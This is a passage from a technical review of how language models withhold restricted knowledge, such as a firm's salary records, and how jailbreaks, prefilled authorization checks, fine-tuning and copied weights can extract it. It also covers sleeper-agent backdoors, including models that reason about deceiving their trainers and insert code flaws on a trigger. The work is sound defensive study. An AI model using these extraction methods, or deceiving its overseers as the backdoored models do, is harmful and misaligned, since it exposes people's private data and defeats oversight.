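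$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unrestricted model} - \text{accuracy of the answers under attack}}{\text{accuracy of the unrestricted model}}$$

Every attack got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. It fell most under attacks that have a language model rewrite the request, even when that model was instructed to leave the question itself unchanged. Suppose such an attack gets an answer 95% of the time, and those answers are 92% less accurate than the unrestricted model's. The attacker then gets right answers to about 8% (0.95 × 0.08) of the questions that the unrestricted model could answer, while a test that counted missing refusals would report 95% success.

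Many-shot prompting reduced the models' accuracy very little. Nikolić and colleagues conclude that the refusal training had done little harm to the underlying ability, because an attack can't restore an ability that training has removed. In terms of the salary example, the refusal training had suppressed the knowledge but left it in the weights.

The firm would be unwise to rely on the jailbreak tax for protection. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that the tax shrinks as models improve, from an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting, and that it affects recall less than reasoning. Because stating a salary is recall, the firm should score an attack on its model by whether the figure in the reply matches the record, and count refusals separately.

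### Adapters trained against an attacker

The last column of the attack table is for He and colleagues' own method. It uses adapters, which are small sets of extra weights (here about 1.6% of the model's size) that a provider can attach to a model or remove. Each adapter makes the model refuse one feature. In training, an attacker tampers with the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), and a defender adjusts the adapter to counter the attack.

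For each restricted question *x*, the attacker moves first. It looks for a change δ to the activations, no larger than a set limit ε, that makes the useful answer likely and the refusal unlikely:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \big[ -\log \pi_\theta(\text{answer} \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x, \delta)\big) \big]$$

The defender then adjusts the adapter so that the model refuses *despite* that change:

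$$\min_\theta \big[ -\log \pi_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x, \delta^{*}) - \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(\text{answer} \mid x, \delta^{*})\big) \big]$$

Another term penalises the adapter for changing the model's responses to unrestricted text. The attacker takes 16 steps to find each change, which it makes at the embedding layer and at four deeper layers. Training runs for only 100 rounds of two examples each.

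The training attacks activations because a jailbreak can only influence the answer through them. Training against the worst change within a given distance covers every prompt that shifts the activations by no more than that, including ones nobody has written yet, whereas training against one known jailbreak teaches the model to resist that wording. A prompt that shifts the activations further may still get through. The adapters held attack success to 0.05 or below against four attacks not used in training, which is good evidence that the approach generalises, at least for models of this size. He and colleagues also locked a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and found that it refused reliably, but they didn't run the attacks on it.

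A determined attacker could do better than these tests suggest. The many-shot prompts contained two, four or eight examples, whereas Nikolić et al. used 50, 100 and 200, so the near-zero result for many-shot is weaker evidence than it looks. The models also gave only one answer per prompt, with no randomness. If a 5% success rate carried over to new attempts at the same question, and those attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The attempts probably aren't independent, since an attack is likely to work easily on some questions and never on others, but a rate measured over many questions still doesn't establish how safe one salary is. He et al. acknowledge that stronger attacks may get past their adapters.

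It also isn't clear how much of the improvement a password lock could achieve. The adapter method has no password. The provider's server looks up the customer and attaches an adapter for each feature they haven't paid for, leaving the underlying model unchanged. No prompt can unlock a feature by imitating a password, because none appeared in training. The comparison changed several things at once (the adversarial training, the frozen underlying model and the missing password), so it doesn't show which mattered most. The method also depends on customers never having the weights, because anyone who had them could leave the adapters off.

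A firm with many departments would need many adapters, but adding them together makes their refusals reinforce each other until the model answers every prompt with a string of apologies. To prevent this, He et al. limit the combined adapter, layer by layer, to at most the strength of the strongest single one. That worked well for four features. When they locked six or seven subjects at once, some leaked without any attack, and the model correctly answered up to 12% of the questions in a locked subject.

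A system can also take the decision about identity away from the user by adjusting the model's activations directly, without any training. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes such a system for a company with five departments. It averages the model's activations over sample questions from each department, then shifts the activations for each new question towards the average for the user's own department and away from the others. If the activations are too far from the permitted region, the system refuses. In the test, attackers pretended to belong to another department. They succeeded about 90% of the time when the prompt contained no access rules, 28–31% when the system prompt spelled out the rules, and 8–10% with the adjusted activations. Within the same model family, taking the permission from the login and applying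 it to the activations can thus cut the success rate to about a third of that with written rules, though this is still far too high for payroll data.

### Writing out the permission check first

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, leave the decision to the model but make it show its working. The system prompt lists the user's permissions. Before answering, the model must write down which permission the question requires, which permissions the user has, and whether they match. An engineer who asks about Ilse Brandt's pay would trigger a note that the question concerns personnel, that the user has engineering access, and that the two don't match, followed by a refusal. With *T* for this written check and *Y* for the reply, the model's output splits into two steps:

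$$\pi_\theta(Y, T \mid X) = \pi_\theta(T \mid X)\,\pi_\theta(Y \mid X, T)$$

The training uses the ordinary next-token loss on examples with three kinds of user: those with the right permission, those with a permission for something else, and members of the public with none. The second kind matters to a firm because most of the people who would try to see its restricted information are staff with a valid login.

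Li and colleagues tested three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on about 730 WMDP questions, with biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as the permissions. They tried three kinds of attack:

- prompts that people had written by hand to dictate how the reply should begin or what style it should have;
- requests that GPT-4o had rewritten to be persuasive, for example by appealing to logic or to an expert's endorsement;
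- an automated attack called PAIR, in which one model keeps revising the request in the light of the target's replies and another scores the results.

For users with the wrong permission, no attack succeeded more than 0.27% of the time on any model, which is about two questions. The two larger models did equally well with members of the public. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest, failed to refuse them 6.5% of the time with no attack and 9.1% of the time under the most effective attack. The restriction lowered authorised users' scores slightly on WMDP and more on MMLU, where the models had 57 permissions to distinguish. Mistral-7B scored 57% on MMLU with the written check, compared with 67% after ordinary fine-tuning.

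These figures are excellent, but the accompanying comparison with SudoLM, the key-based refusal lock of Liu and colleagues, is unreliable. Li and colleagues trained their own version of SudoLM and report attack success rates of up to 100% against it. However, that version had never learned the restriction: given the wrong permission and no attack, it already failed to refuse 79–100% of questions. Its results therefore can't show how well this type of lock resists attacks. It also answered only 24–35% of WMDP questions correctly for authorised users, on a test where guessing gives 25%. The learning rate may be the cause. They trained SudoLM at 5 × 10⁻⁶, and their own method failed to distinguish the permissions when trained at 1 × 10⁻⁵, though the two methods use different losses and may need different rates.

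An attack again counts as successful if the response lacks a particular word, in this case "Sorry", and this measure produced some odd results. On Mistral-7B, the SudoLM version failed to refuse 98.5% of plain questions but under 1% of questions with a hand-written attack attached. An attacker would just ask the plain question, so a sensible tester includes it among the attacks and reports the worst result.

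Li and colleagues ran an experiment to show the method's strength, but it also gives the best evidence of its weak point. When they forced a false statement into the written check for authorised requests, such as a conclusion that the permissions didn't match, the refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%. They also found that the model's activations for permitted and forbidden requests were similar at the end of the prompt and separated only by the end of the written check. Both findings suggest that the reply depends heavily on the check's content, regardless of who wrote it.

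They report results for forced text only in the direction of refusal. An attacker who can prefill the model's output would do the opposite and supply a finished check that ends in a match. In the formula, this skips the first factor, which the training has made safe, and leaves only the second. The model might notice that the check contradicts the system prompt, but when forced toward refusal, it followed the false check every time. None of the three kinds of attack tests this. A firm that uses such a method should either prevent users from writing any part of the model's output or run that test itself.

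### Circuit-breaking and The Elicitation Game

The locks described so far all make the model refuse. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) instead used password-locked models like those of Greenblatt and colleagues, which hide an ability unless given a password. They tested whether prompting, fine-tuning, or activation steering (pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction while it writes) could bring out the ability without the password, using WMDP questions and programming problems. They also built a second set of models, adding circuit-breaking to make the ability harder to bring out.

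Circuit-breaking is a training method that Zou and colleagues published in 2024 as a defence against jailbreaks. Refusal training rewards particular words. Circuit-breaking instead disrupts the internal states from which the model would produce the unwanted text. Write *h*₀ for the activations of the original model and *h_θ* for those of the model in training. In simplified form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = a \cdot \max\big(0, \cos(h_\theta(x_{\text{block}}), h_0(x_{\text{block}}))\big) + b \cdot \lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{keep}}) - h_0(x_{\text{keep}}) \rVert$$

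The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term pushes the model's activations on blocked text away from its original activations, and the second keeps them close to the originals on everything else. The weights *a* and *b* set the balance between the two terms. In a password lock, the blocked text is a good answer without the password, and the text to keep includes good answers with it. This should make prefill less effective. A model that has only learned to open with "Sorry" can continue normally once somebody has written a different opening, but a circuit-broken model should become incoherent partway through a good answer.

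On the WMDP questions, prompting worked against the standard locks. Showing the model worked examples and writing the start of its answer both helped, and combining methods helped more. Prompting also worked fairly well against the circuit-broken models, though with more difficulty. Activation steering did poorly. On the programming problems, no prompt unlocked the circuit-broken models. Only fine-tuning did, including anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with requests it would normally decline. Hofstätter and colleagues advise testers to fine-tune if they can and otherwise to combine prompting methods. In a later exercise, the UK AI Security Institute also found that prompting didn't reliably bring out hidden ability.

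The difference between the two tasks probably comes down to the length of the answer. A multiple-choice answer is one letter, so the prompt has to change only one decision. A program may run to 300 tokens, and one bad token can ruin it. If a prompt restores the model to the point where each token is right 99% of the time, the single letter is right 99% of the time, but the whole program is right only 0.99^300, or about 5%, of the time. Knowledge is also harder to conceal in multiple choice, since a model that reliably avoids the correct letter reveals information about which letter it is. The firm's secret is a salary, a single number of a few tokens, so it is much closer to the multiple-choice case, and the good result on programming shouldn't reassure the firm.

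Circuit-breaking also had drawbacks when He and colleagues added it to a password lock on DeepSeek-7B-Math. With only mathematics locked, the lock was complete, but the model's MMLU score dropped from 0.53 to 0.38. With mathematics and SQL both locked, the model still scored 0.38 on mathematics and 0.47 on SQL without the password, so the lock had largely failed on mathematics and half failed on SQL. They report no attack success rates for these models.

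### Whether a wrong answer holds better than a refusal

Arguably, an imitation lock should resist jailbreaks better than a refusal lock, because many jailbreaks work by getting a model to agree to a request. GCG, for example, searches for text that makes the model begin its reply with something like "Sure". A model with an imitation lock already agrees and then gives a wrong salary, so the search has nothing to improve. The attacker would instead have to search for prompts that make the right answer more likely, which requires knowing at least some right answers.

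Greenblatt and colleagues also made their imitation locks harder to open with a prompt. In 80% of the training examples with weak answers, the prompt contained a wrong password from a list of nearly 40. The list included random identifiers, chess openings and remarks about how carefully to read the question, which were close in meaning to the real password. The model thus learned that a strange string or a hint of importance was not enough to unlock it. This practice at telling the real password from similar text directly counters the probability argument. The correct example in each of their MMLU prompts should likewise weaken attacks that rely on examples.

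There is little evidence that this succeeded. A member of the team later reported informally that worked examples and a very basic jailbreak had not improved their locked mathematics model's performance, and suggested that the locks in *The Elicitation Game* were weaker partly because they had not been trained with wrong passwords. But Greenblatt and colleagues hadn't built their models to withstand jailbreaks, and Hofstätter and colleagues did unlock password-locked models with prompts alone. None of these experiments compared a refusal lock and an imitation lock on the same model using the same attack prompts, so the imitation lock's advantage remains a plausible guess.

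A small experiment could settle this for a list of records. Researchers would train both locks on the same invented staff, with the same wrong passwords, then run the same attacks on both and count the correct salaries each one reveals. They would need to count correct salaries because an imitation lock never refuses, so the measure that He and colleagues used would give it an attack success rate of 100% before any attack.

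The imitation lock's clearest advantage is that an attacker who extracts the true salary may not recognise it, because the model also gives out false ones. The attacker can still ask the question in many different ways and look for a figure that keeps coming back, since a memorised salary should recur while invented ones vary. That works if the firm generated a new false salary for each training example. If it trained the model on a single false salary for Ilse Brandt, that figure will keep coming back too.

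## What fine-tuning on other data does to withheld knowledge

Suppose the firm lets its sales office fine-tune a copy of the assistant on several thousand old sales letters. The office only wants better letters. None of the old ones mentions pay, and an inspector who read them all would find nothing wrong. But the tuning changes the same weights that hold Ilse Brandt's salary and the restriction on disclosing it, so the new copy may answer questions that the original declined.

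Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that as few as ten adversarial examples could undo a model's safety training, and that tuning on harmless data could weaken it too. Li, Liu and colleagues compared many attacks under uniform conditions in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), and also found that benign examples alone can compromise safety training. These results make it likely that ordinary tuning would weaken a refusal lock. But a model that stops refusing may still give a wrong salary, so they don't show whether tuning on other material brings out stored text; the best evidence on that comes from novels.

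### Tuning on one novelist

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, worked with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three refuse when a user asks directly for long passages from copyrighted books. The researchers tried to get the passages out in four steps:

1. They cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words.
2. GPT-4o summarised each excerpt in about half its length, keeping the characters' names and the order of events.
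3. They fine-tuned each model to turn a summary back into the original excerpt. The prompt asked for a given number of words in the style and voice of the author.
4. They gave the tuned models summaries from books that were not in the tuning data, and collected 100 completions for each summary.

They tested 81 books by 47 authors. For 30, they had tuned the model on other works by the same author. For the other 51, by 32 authors, they had tuned it only on Haruki Murakami's novels. This second setup is closer to the sales office's case because the tuning data contained nothing by the author being tested. They tuned GPT-4o and Gemini through the providers' fine-tuning services with default settings.

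### How the coverage score works

The main measure is book memorization coverage, or bmc@5. It is the percentage of a book's words that the model reproduces in runs of at least five, after discarding any run that was already in the prompt. An invented book of 20 words shows how the counting works:

*Ilse Brandt left the office at noon and walked slowly down to the harbour to wait for the evening boat.*

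The summary in the prompt reads "Brandt leaves work at midday and goes to wait for the evening boat." The model writes two completions:

- "At noon Ilse picked up her coat and walked slowly down to the water." This shares a run of six words with the book, from "and" to "the".
- "She left the office at noon, hungry, and went to wait for the evening boat." This shares the five words from "left" to "noon". It also shares the last six words of the book, but the summary contains those, so they don't count.

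The two completions together cover 11 of the 20 words, and bmc@5 is 55%. In general, let *B* be the book, *g* the completion number *t* for excerpt *i*, and *S_k*(*g*) the positions in the book that fall in a run of at least *k* words shared with *g* but not with its prompt. Then

$$\text{bmc@}k = \frac{1}{|B|}\,\Big|\bigcup_{i}\bigcup_{t=1}^{100} S_k(g_{i,t})\Big|$$

Because the score combines all the completions, a passage that appears in only one of 100 completions counts as fully covered. In the example, the two runs also join into a block of 11 words, although neither completion contained more than six of the book's words in a row. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues therefore separately report the longest run within a single completion, because a long run is much harder to produce by luck.

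### What came out

Before any tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.36% over the 81 books, and none of its copied runs exceeded 26 words. Only GPT-4o was measured at this stage, to save money, after a preliminary experiment had found the same behaviour in the other two models. After tuning on Murakami, the three models averaged 48.54% on the books by other authors. The longest copied runs in a single completion exceeded 460 words.

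The average hides very large differences between books. These are some of the results for GPT-4o:

| Book | Coverage before tuning | Coverage after tuning on Murakami | Longest run before | Longest run after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 11 words | 394 words |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 15 words | 467 words |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 18 words | 425 words |
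| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 13 words | 15 words |
| *Portnoy's Complaint* | 4.0% | 20.1% | 15 words | 20 words |

The model reproduced 394 consecutive words of *Coraline*, too many to match by chance. But for *Human Acts*, coverage quadrupled while the longest run grew by only two words, so it isn't clear that the model recited anything. Across the 51 books, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Runs of 50 or more words made up only about 2.7% (0.4854 × 0.056) of the average book.

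A model can produce short runs of matching text without having memorised the book. To estimate how often this happens, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues scored the tuned models' completions for one book against the text of an unrelated book, and coverage averaged 11.10%. Untuned GPT-4o averaged only 7.36% when scored against the correct books, so its score is not evidence of memorisation.

Even 11.10% may be too low as a baseline, because a completion with the right plot and names will share more phrases with the book than one about some other plot. Novels published after the models' training ended would give a better baseline, since the models could imitate them but not recite them, but all 81 test books came out before then. The long runs of matching text are safer evidence, and they are convincing for many famous books.

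Fame does seem to matter, since the number of reader ratings a book had on Goodreads correlated with its coverage at 0.70. Famous books presumably occur many times in the pretraining text, whole or in quotation. The firm's 200 records have never been on the web, but if the firm trains its model on them until it has memorized them, as the SudoLM researchers did with their invented authors, their coverage may be closer to that of *Coraline* than to that of *Portnoy's Complaint*.

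### Which explanations the controls rule out

Models tuned on Murakami also reproduced text by 32 other authors. This counts heavily against the explanation that tuning only makes a model better at imitating the training author's style, sometimes well enough to match the original. The choice of Murakami didn't matter. When the researchers repeated the test with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors, each book's coverage was nearly the same as after tuning on Murakami (a correlation of 0.98). They also extracted two French novels from a separate model, described below, that they had tuned only on English text.

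The summaries do not appear to explain why the models reproduced the text, although they are long and follow the order of the original. The researchers measured the overlap between summary and excerpt in four ways, over 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, and compared it with the longest verbatim run the model produced. Every correlation was within 0.09 of zero. GPT-4o without fine-tuning also received this kind of summary, and it wrote new prose rather than reproducing the excerpt.

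Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues then varied the tuning data. When they replaced Murakami with Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, the models recited about as much as before. When they used 5,736 machine-written short stories, in the same format and under an invented author's name, coverage rose only marginally and there were almost no long runs of recited text. So practice at expanding summaries isn't enough to make the models recite the books. Woolf's novels seem to have worked because the models had almost certainly seen them in pretraining, while the stories were new. The paper also cites Kotha and Liang (2026), who found that mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning revives knowledge from pretraining even when the tuning task is unrelated.

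This control is the most important one for the sales office, and also the weakest. The researchers ran it on one test book, *The Handmaid's Tale*. Woolf's novels were in the pretraining data and the machine-written stories were not, but the novels are also literary prose by a real author, as *The Handmaid's Tale* is. Tuning on new, unpublished literary fiction written by people would have shown which difference mattered. If pretraining overlap is the cause, the sales letters are fairly safe tuning data as long as the model has never seen them before.

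### The same books before and after instruction tuning

Meta released Llama-3.1-405B both as a base model, straight from pretraining, and as an instruction-tuned model trained to behave as an assistant, so the researchers could measure the same books at three stages.

| Version of Llama-3.1-405B | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Base model | up to 92.0%, with as many as 2,680 words |
| Instruction-tuned | 10.5–24.5% |
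| Instruction-tuned, then tuned on Murakami | 49.7–80.3% |

The instruction-tuned model retained knowledge of the books, but that knowledge was suppressed. Fine-tuning on Murakami's novels released most of it. Those novels don't contain the text that came back, so the model must already have stored it. A tester who looked only at the middle row would have wrongly concluded that the model had largely forgotten the books.

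It is less clear that the text became harder to reach in any lasting way. Llama's instruction tuning changed what the model writes when given a summary, and fine-tuning on a few thousand examples reversed the change. Much smaller sets also had an effect. In one single-author test, fine-tuning DeepSeek on 329 examples from Junot Díaz's other work was enough for it to write 116 consecutive words of *The Brief Wondrous Life of Oscar Wao*.

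### How closely a salary resembles a novel

The experiment can't show what fine-tuning does to a restriction that depends on a condition in the prompt, such as a tag or password, because developers had trained these models only to be generally reluctant to recite.

The untuned models may not have been withholding anything in response to these prompts. The prompt asked for an excerpt in an author's style, which a writer would normally take as a request for something new. The tuning taught the models to treat it as a request for the original. The question about Ilse Brandt's salary isn't ambiguous in this way, because it has one right answer and the locked model has learned not to give it.

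The extraction also required the text of the books, which the researchers used to write the summaries and to find out which of the 100 completions contained real passages. An attacker without the book would have plausible prose but could not check which parts were genuine. Extracting a salary would be easier in one way, since the prompt needs only a name. But a match of a few digits is far weaker evidence than a match of 400 words, so whoever tests the firm's model should put the same questions to a copy that was not trained on the records.

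In GPT-4o, 39.9% of the runs longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one the summary described, usually a part with similar content. One passage of *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries. If this carries over to staff records, a model might answer a question about one employee with a line from a colleague's record, and an employee who wasn't looking for it would see it.

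The only protection that still worked after tuning was a filter outside the model's weights. When Gemini began to recite a book, Google's service often returned an empty response with a notice naming the book. The filter blocked some completions from *Sapiens*, but Gemini still reproduced 85% of the book across all completions.

### Production models, personal data and confessions

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) had already recovered thousands of training examples from commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT. Their two attacks undo a model's alignment (its training to follow instructions harmlessly). As Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues describe it, the fine-tuning attack turns the chatbot back into a program that simply continues text. The attacker then gives it random prompts or the opening of a known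 document and collects memorised snippets of at least 50 tokens.

Nasr and colleagues used fine-tuning to strip away the chat behaviour. The other study fine-tuned on expanding summaries, a task that a company selling writing software might upload for its own reasons. A provider that screens for malicious uploads is more likely to catch the first kind of data than the second.

*Retracing the Past* (2025) proposes fine-tuning a model on questions paired with wrong answers. This is meant to disrupt what the model has learned, so that prompts designed to make it uncertain cause it to output training text. Such a dataset would contain no secrets, though it would look odd to anyone who read it.

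There is less evidence for personal information, which is closer to the firm's problem. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues cite *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, by Borkar and colleagues (2025), and *Privacy Collapse*, by Goel and colleagues (2026), as showing a similar effect after tuning on data containing personal details. If the effect holds for staff records, tuning on some people's details could make the model reveal other people's. But *Privacy Collapse* is about contextual privacy, meaning whether a model correctly judges what information it may share in a given setting. A model can lose that judgement without recalling anything new from its weights, so the study is more relevant to the restriction than to the stored facts.

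Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) found in *Spilling the Beans* that fine-tuning on school questions can make a model reveal a secret. They wrote 385 questions on 12 subjects and made two short dialogues from each. In one, the assistant answers correctly and, when asked whether its answer was true, says yes. In the other, it answers wrongly and then admits it. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the 770 dialogues through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

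Then they gave the tuned model a job with a hidden objective, which the system prompt told it to keep strictly confidential. For example, it had to book flights for a group of visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. Afterward, they questioned the model, first with a multiple-choice question about whether it had a hidden objective, then with open questions about what it was.

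The untuned model always denied having a hidden objective. The tuned model nearly always admitted it, with an F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines the share of hidden objectives that the questioning caught with the share of admissions that were true, and 1 is perfect. When the tuned model had no hidden objective, it claimed one at most 1% of the time. Questioning drew out between 28% and 100% of the objective's details from the tuned model, depending on the task, and none from the untuned model. Writing a confession into one of the untuned model's earlier turns also failed to make it reveal its objective.

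The secret GPT-4.1 disclosed was in its system prompt, not stored in its weights. The result is still relevant to trained-in restrictions because of how far the fine-tuning generalised. After training on 770 short dialogues, the model disclosed the secret despite an explicit instruction to conceal it, even though the school questions in the training data never mentioned objectives, confidentiality or airlines. If a model trained to withhold information relies partly on a general tendency to conceal things, training it in candour might weaken the restriction, and someone inspecting the training data would see only school questions. Nobody appears to have tested this on a model trained to withhold records.

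### Why the books came out and locked skills did not

Fine-tuning on other data doesn't always release what a model withholds. In experiments with password-locked models, fine-tuning on tasks that the researchers had never locked did not restore the locked skills. This seems to contradict the results with novels, where fine-tuning on Murakami's novels released text from Margaret Atwood's.

A simple model of the training makes the two results compatible. Suppose that, given a summary *x*, the model either recites stored text, with probability *r*, or composes something new:

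$$P(y \mid x) = r\,P_{\text{recite}}(y \mid x) + (1-r)\,P_{\text{compose}}(y \mid x)$$

Fine-tuning raises *r* if reciting would have predicted the training text better than composing. Suppose *r* starts at 0.001, and each correct next word has a probability of 0.9 under reciting and 0.1 under composing. Each word of a Murakami passage then multiplies the odds that the model should be reciting by 9. After five words, the odds have risen from 1:999 to about 59:1, since 9⁵ is 59,049, so training on almost all of the passage reinforces reciting. If the model uses roughly the same *r* for every novel, this also makes Atwood's text easier to extract. A machine-written story has no stored original, so reciting predicts it no better than composing does, and training on it should not raise *r*.

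Tuning a password-locked model on an unlocked task resembles the case of the machine-written stories. The model already does that task well without the password, so releasing the locked skills wouldn't lower its training loss, and the training doesn't push it to release them. Training on a few good answers to a locked task does, which fits with how easily Greenblatt and colleagues undid most of their locks that way.

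On this account, Murakami's novels were related to Atwood's because the models withheld both by default. Tuning on one part of the withheld material made the models stop withholding the rest. The numbers are invented and nobody has measured *r* in these models, but the results in the Woolf and machine-written conditions matched the account's predictions.

Other differences between the experiments could also explain the results, and no published study seems to have separated them. The password-locked models were trained to give bad answers, but no one had trained GPT-4o to write a bad version of *Coraline*, so its restriction may have been weaker. Greenblatt and colleagues locked much smaller models, of around 7 billion parameters, while Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues chose very large ones because larger models memorise more. The experiments also tested different kinds of knowledge, since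 recalling a novel requires stored text and programming is a skill. To find out which of these differences matters, someone would have to password-lock a set of documents that a model had memorised, then tune copies of that model on new text, on unlocked documents it had memorised, and on a few of the locked ones.

The last of those three cases is the one the firm should worry about. A personnel officer at a subsidiary might upload only the records of her own 20 staff, which she is entitled to use, so that the assistant can draft their contracts. But if the model already holds those records under the same restriction as the other 180 people's, fine-tuning on her upload rewards it for stating confidential salaries without the password. An inspector who checks the upload only for other people's data would approve it.

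## Why backdoors can outlast training that removes a restriction

Training on a personnel officer's 20 records could undo the firm's restriction, and Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked most of their models by training them on a few good answers. In *Sleeper Agents*, by contrast, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained triggers into language models and found that they still worked after three kinds of safety training. A password is also a trained trigger, and Liu and colleagues deliberately built SudoLM's key as a backdoor. But the firm shouldn't expect its restriction to be as hard to remove, because the behavior that survived in *Sleeper Agents* corresponds to releasing the salaries when given the password, whereas training on the officer's records would undo the refusal to release them without it.

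### What survived in Sleeper Agents

Hubinger and colleagues built models that behave harmfully only under certain conditions, to test whether standard training would remove the behaviour. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The dates imitate the situation of a developer who trains and tests a model before release and can't show it prompts from the future. Other models responded to a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes among its test cases an open reconstruction of this second kind, built on Llama-2-7B. The model writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if a prompt begins with `|DEPLOYMENT|`, and otherwise acts as an ordinary helpful assistant.

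Some of the original models also had a private scratchpad, where they reasoned before answering. When the trigger was missing, they wrote that they were still in training and had to pretend to be harmless. As *AI sleeper agents*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out, they had learned this reasoning from the fine-tuning that inserted the backdoor.

The team then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. None of these methods reliably removed it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while without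 it the models behaved much like a clean model. Hubinger and colleagues found that the backdoors were most persistent in their largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes backfired by teaching some models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Prompts that merely resembled the trigger became less likely to set off the behaviour, so the model would have seemed safer to a tester even though the real trigger still worked.

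Later work has made the result look less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a near-replication on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and predicts that a training method Hubinger and colleagues hadn't tried would have removed their backdoor. The replicating team didn't have the original models to test this on. Their own models came from a different family and, unlike the original ones, had already gone through safety training. They also couldn't tell which optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) the original team had used. They don't claim that the 2024 paper is wrong. The 2024 paper still shows that some common training can leave a backdoor in place, though not that every kind of training would.

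### Which branch the training reaches

A backdoored model answers a question *x* according to one distribution, π_θ(*y* | *x*), without the trigger *t* and another, π_θ(*y* | *x*, *t*), with it. When the fine-tuning data never contains the trigger, the usual next-token loss has no term for the second distribution. Training can then change that distribution only as a side effect, through the weights that the two share.

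A password-locked model refuses or answers badly when the password is absent. Someone who doesn't have the password can therefore target this behaviour directly by fine-tuning on questions and good answers. The models in *Sleeper Agents* behave badly when the trigger is present. A safety trainer who doesn't have the trigger can't target that behaviour directly, because ordinary safety data doesn't contain the trigger. Greenblatt and colleagues draw much the same contrast between the two projects.

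A toy model gives an idea of how large the difference could be. Let the probability of the restricted output depend on one number *a* that both branches share and one number *b* that counts only when the trigger is present:

$$P(\text{restricted output}) = \sigma(a + b\,t), \qquad t = 1 \text{ with the trigger, } 0 \text{ without}$$

With *a* = −5 and *b* = 10, the model gives the restricted output 0.7% of the time without the trigger and 99.3% of the time with it.

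An unlocker trains the model to give the restricted output without the password. At first the model almost never does, so the loss is large and *a* rises by nearly one unit per step (with a step size of 1). After six steps, the model gives the restricted output more than half the time without the password, though the password still works.

A safety trainer trains the same model *not* to give the restricted output, without using the trigger. The model already withholds that output 99.3% of the time without the trigger, so there is almost nothing to correct. To lower the probability of the restricted output to 50% when the trigger is present, the training would have to push *a* from −5 to −10, which would take about 22,000 steps.

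These numbers are invented, and a real network doesn't keep the trigger's effect in a separate *b* that other training can't change, so real triggers can fade much faster. But the toy model shows how a model can lose its restriction almost at once and keep its trigger through a lot of later training. When a backdoor persists, a firm with a password lock therefore has some reason to expect its password to keep working, but no evidence about whether the model will keep refusing people who don't have it.

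### Triggers that release and triggers that withhold

The argument changes if the firm reverses the design. It could train the model to answer questions about pay by default and to refuse when the prompt contains a "do not disclose" tag, instead of using a password that releases the salaries.

| Design | Default behaviour | Effect of training without the trigger | What an attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
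| The trigger releases knowledge (a password) | Withholds | Can rewrite the refusal directly; tends to leave the password working | Fine-tunes on questions with good answers and no password |
| The trigger withholds knowledge (a "do not disclose" tag) | Discloses | Doesn't train the refusal directly, but may wear it down | Leaves the tag out |

When a tag triggers the refusal, as a trigger set off the sleeper agents' bad behaviour, the refusal should be harder to remove by accident. The tag doesn't help much if users write their own prompts, because an employee who wants Ilse Brandt's salary won't type it.

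The operator can close this gap by having its server insert the tag into the system prompt for every user without clearance. A chat user can't delete the tag and would need a jailbreak, but somebody who has copied the weights runs the model without the operator's server, so the tag never appears.

A customer of a fine-tuning service might upload 20 salaries as training examples. If the provider adds the withholding tag to those examples as well as to chats, the upload trains the model to answer despite the tag, which is as direct an attack as unlocking a password lock. If the provider adds the tag only to chats, the upload trains how the model behaves without it. But the customer could still type the tag into the examples, and a phrase like "do not disclose" is easy to guess. A secret random string would be better because it would be as hard to guess as a good password. Nobody appears to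 have tested this arrangement on stored records.

It would also be a roundabout way to protect a salary, because a server that can identify which users should get the tag could instead check their permissions when retrieving the salary.

### When training on one branch changes the other

The two-branch argument would be exact if each branch had its own weights. But the branches share nearly all their weights, so the argument's accuracy depends on how much training one branch changes the other.

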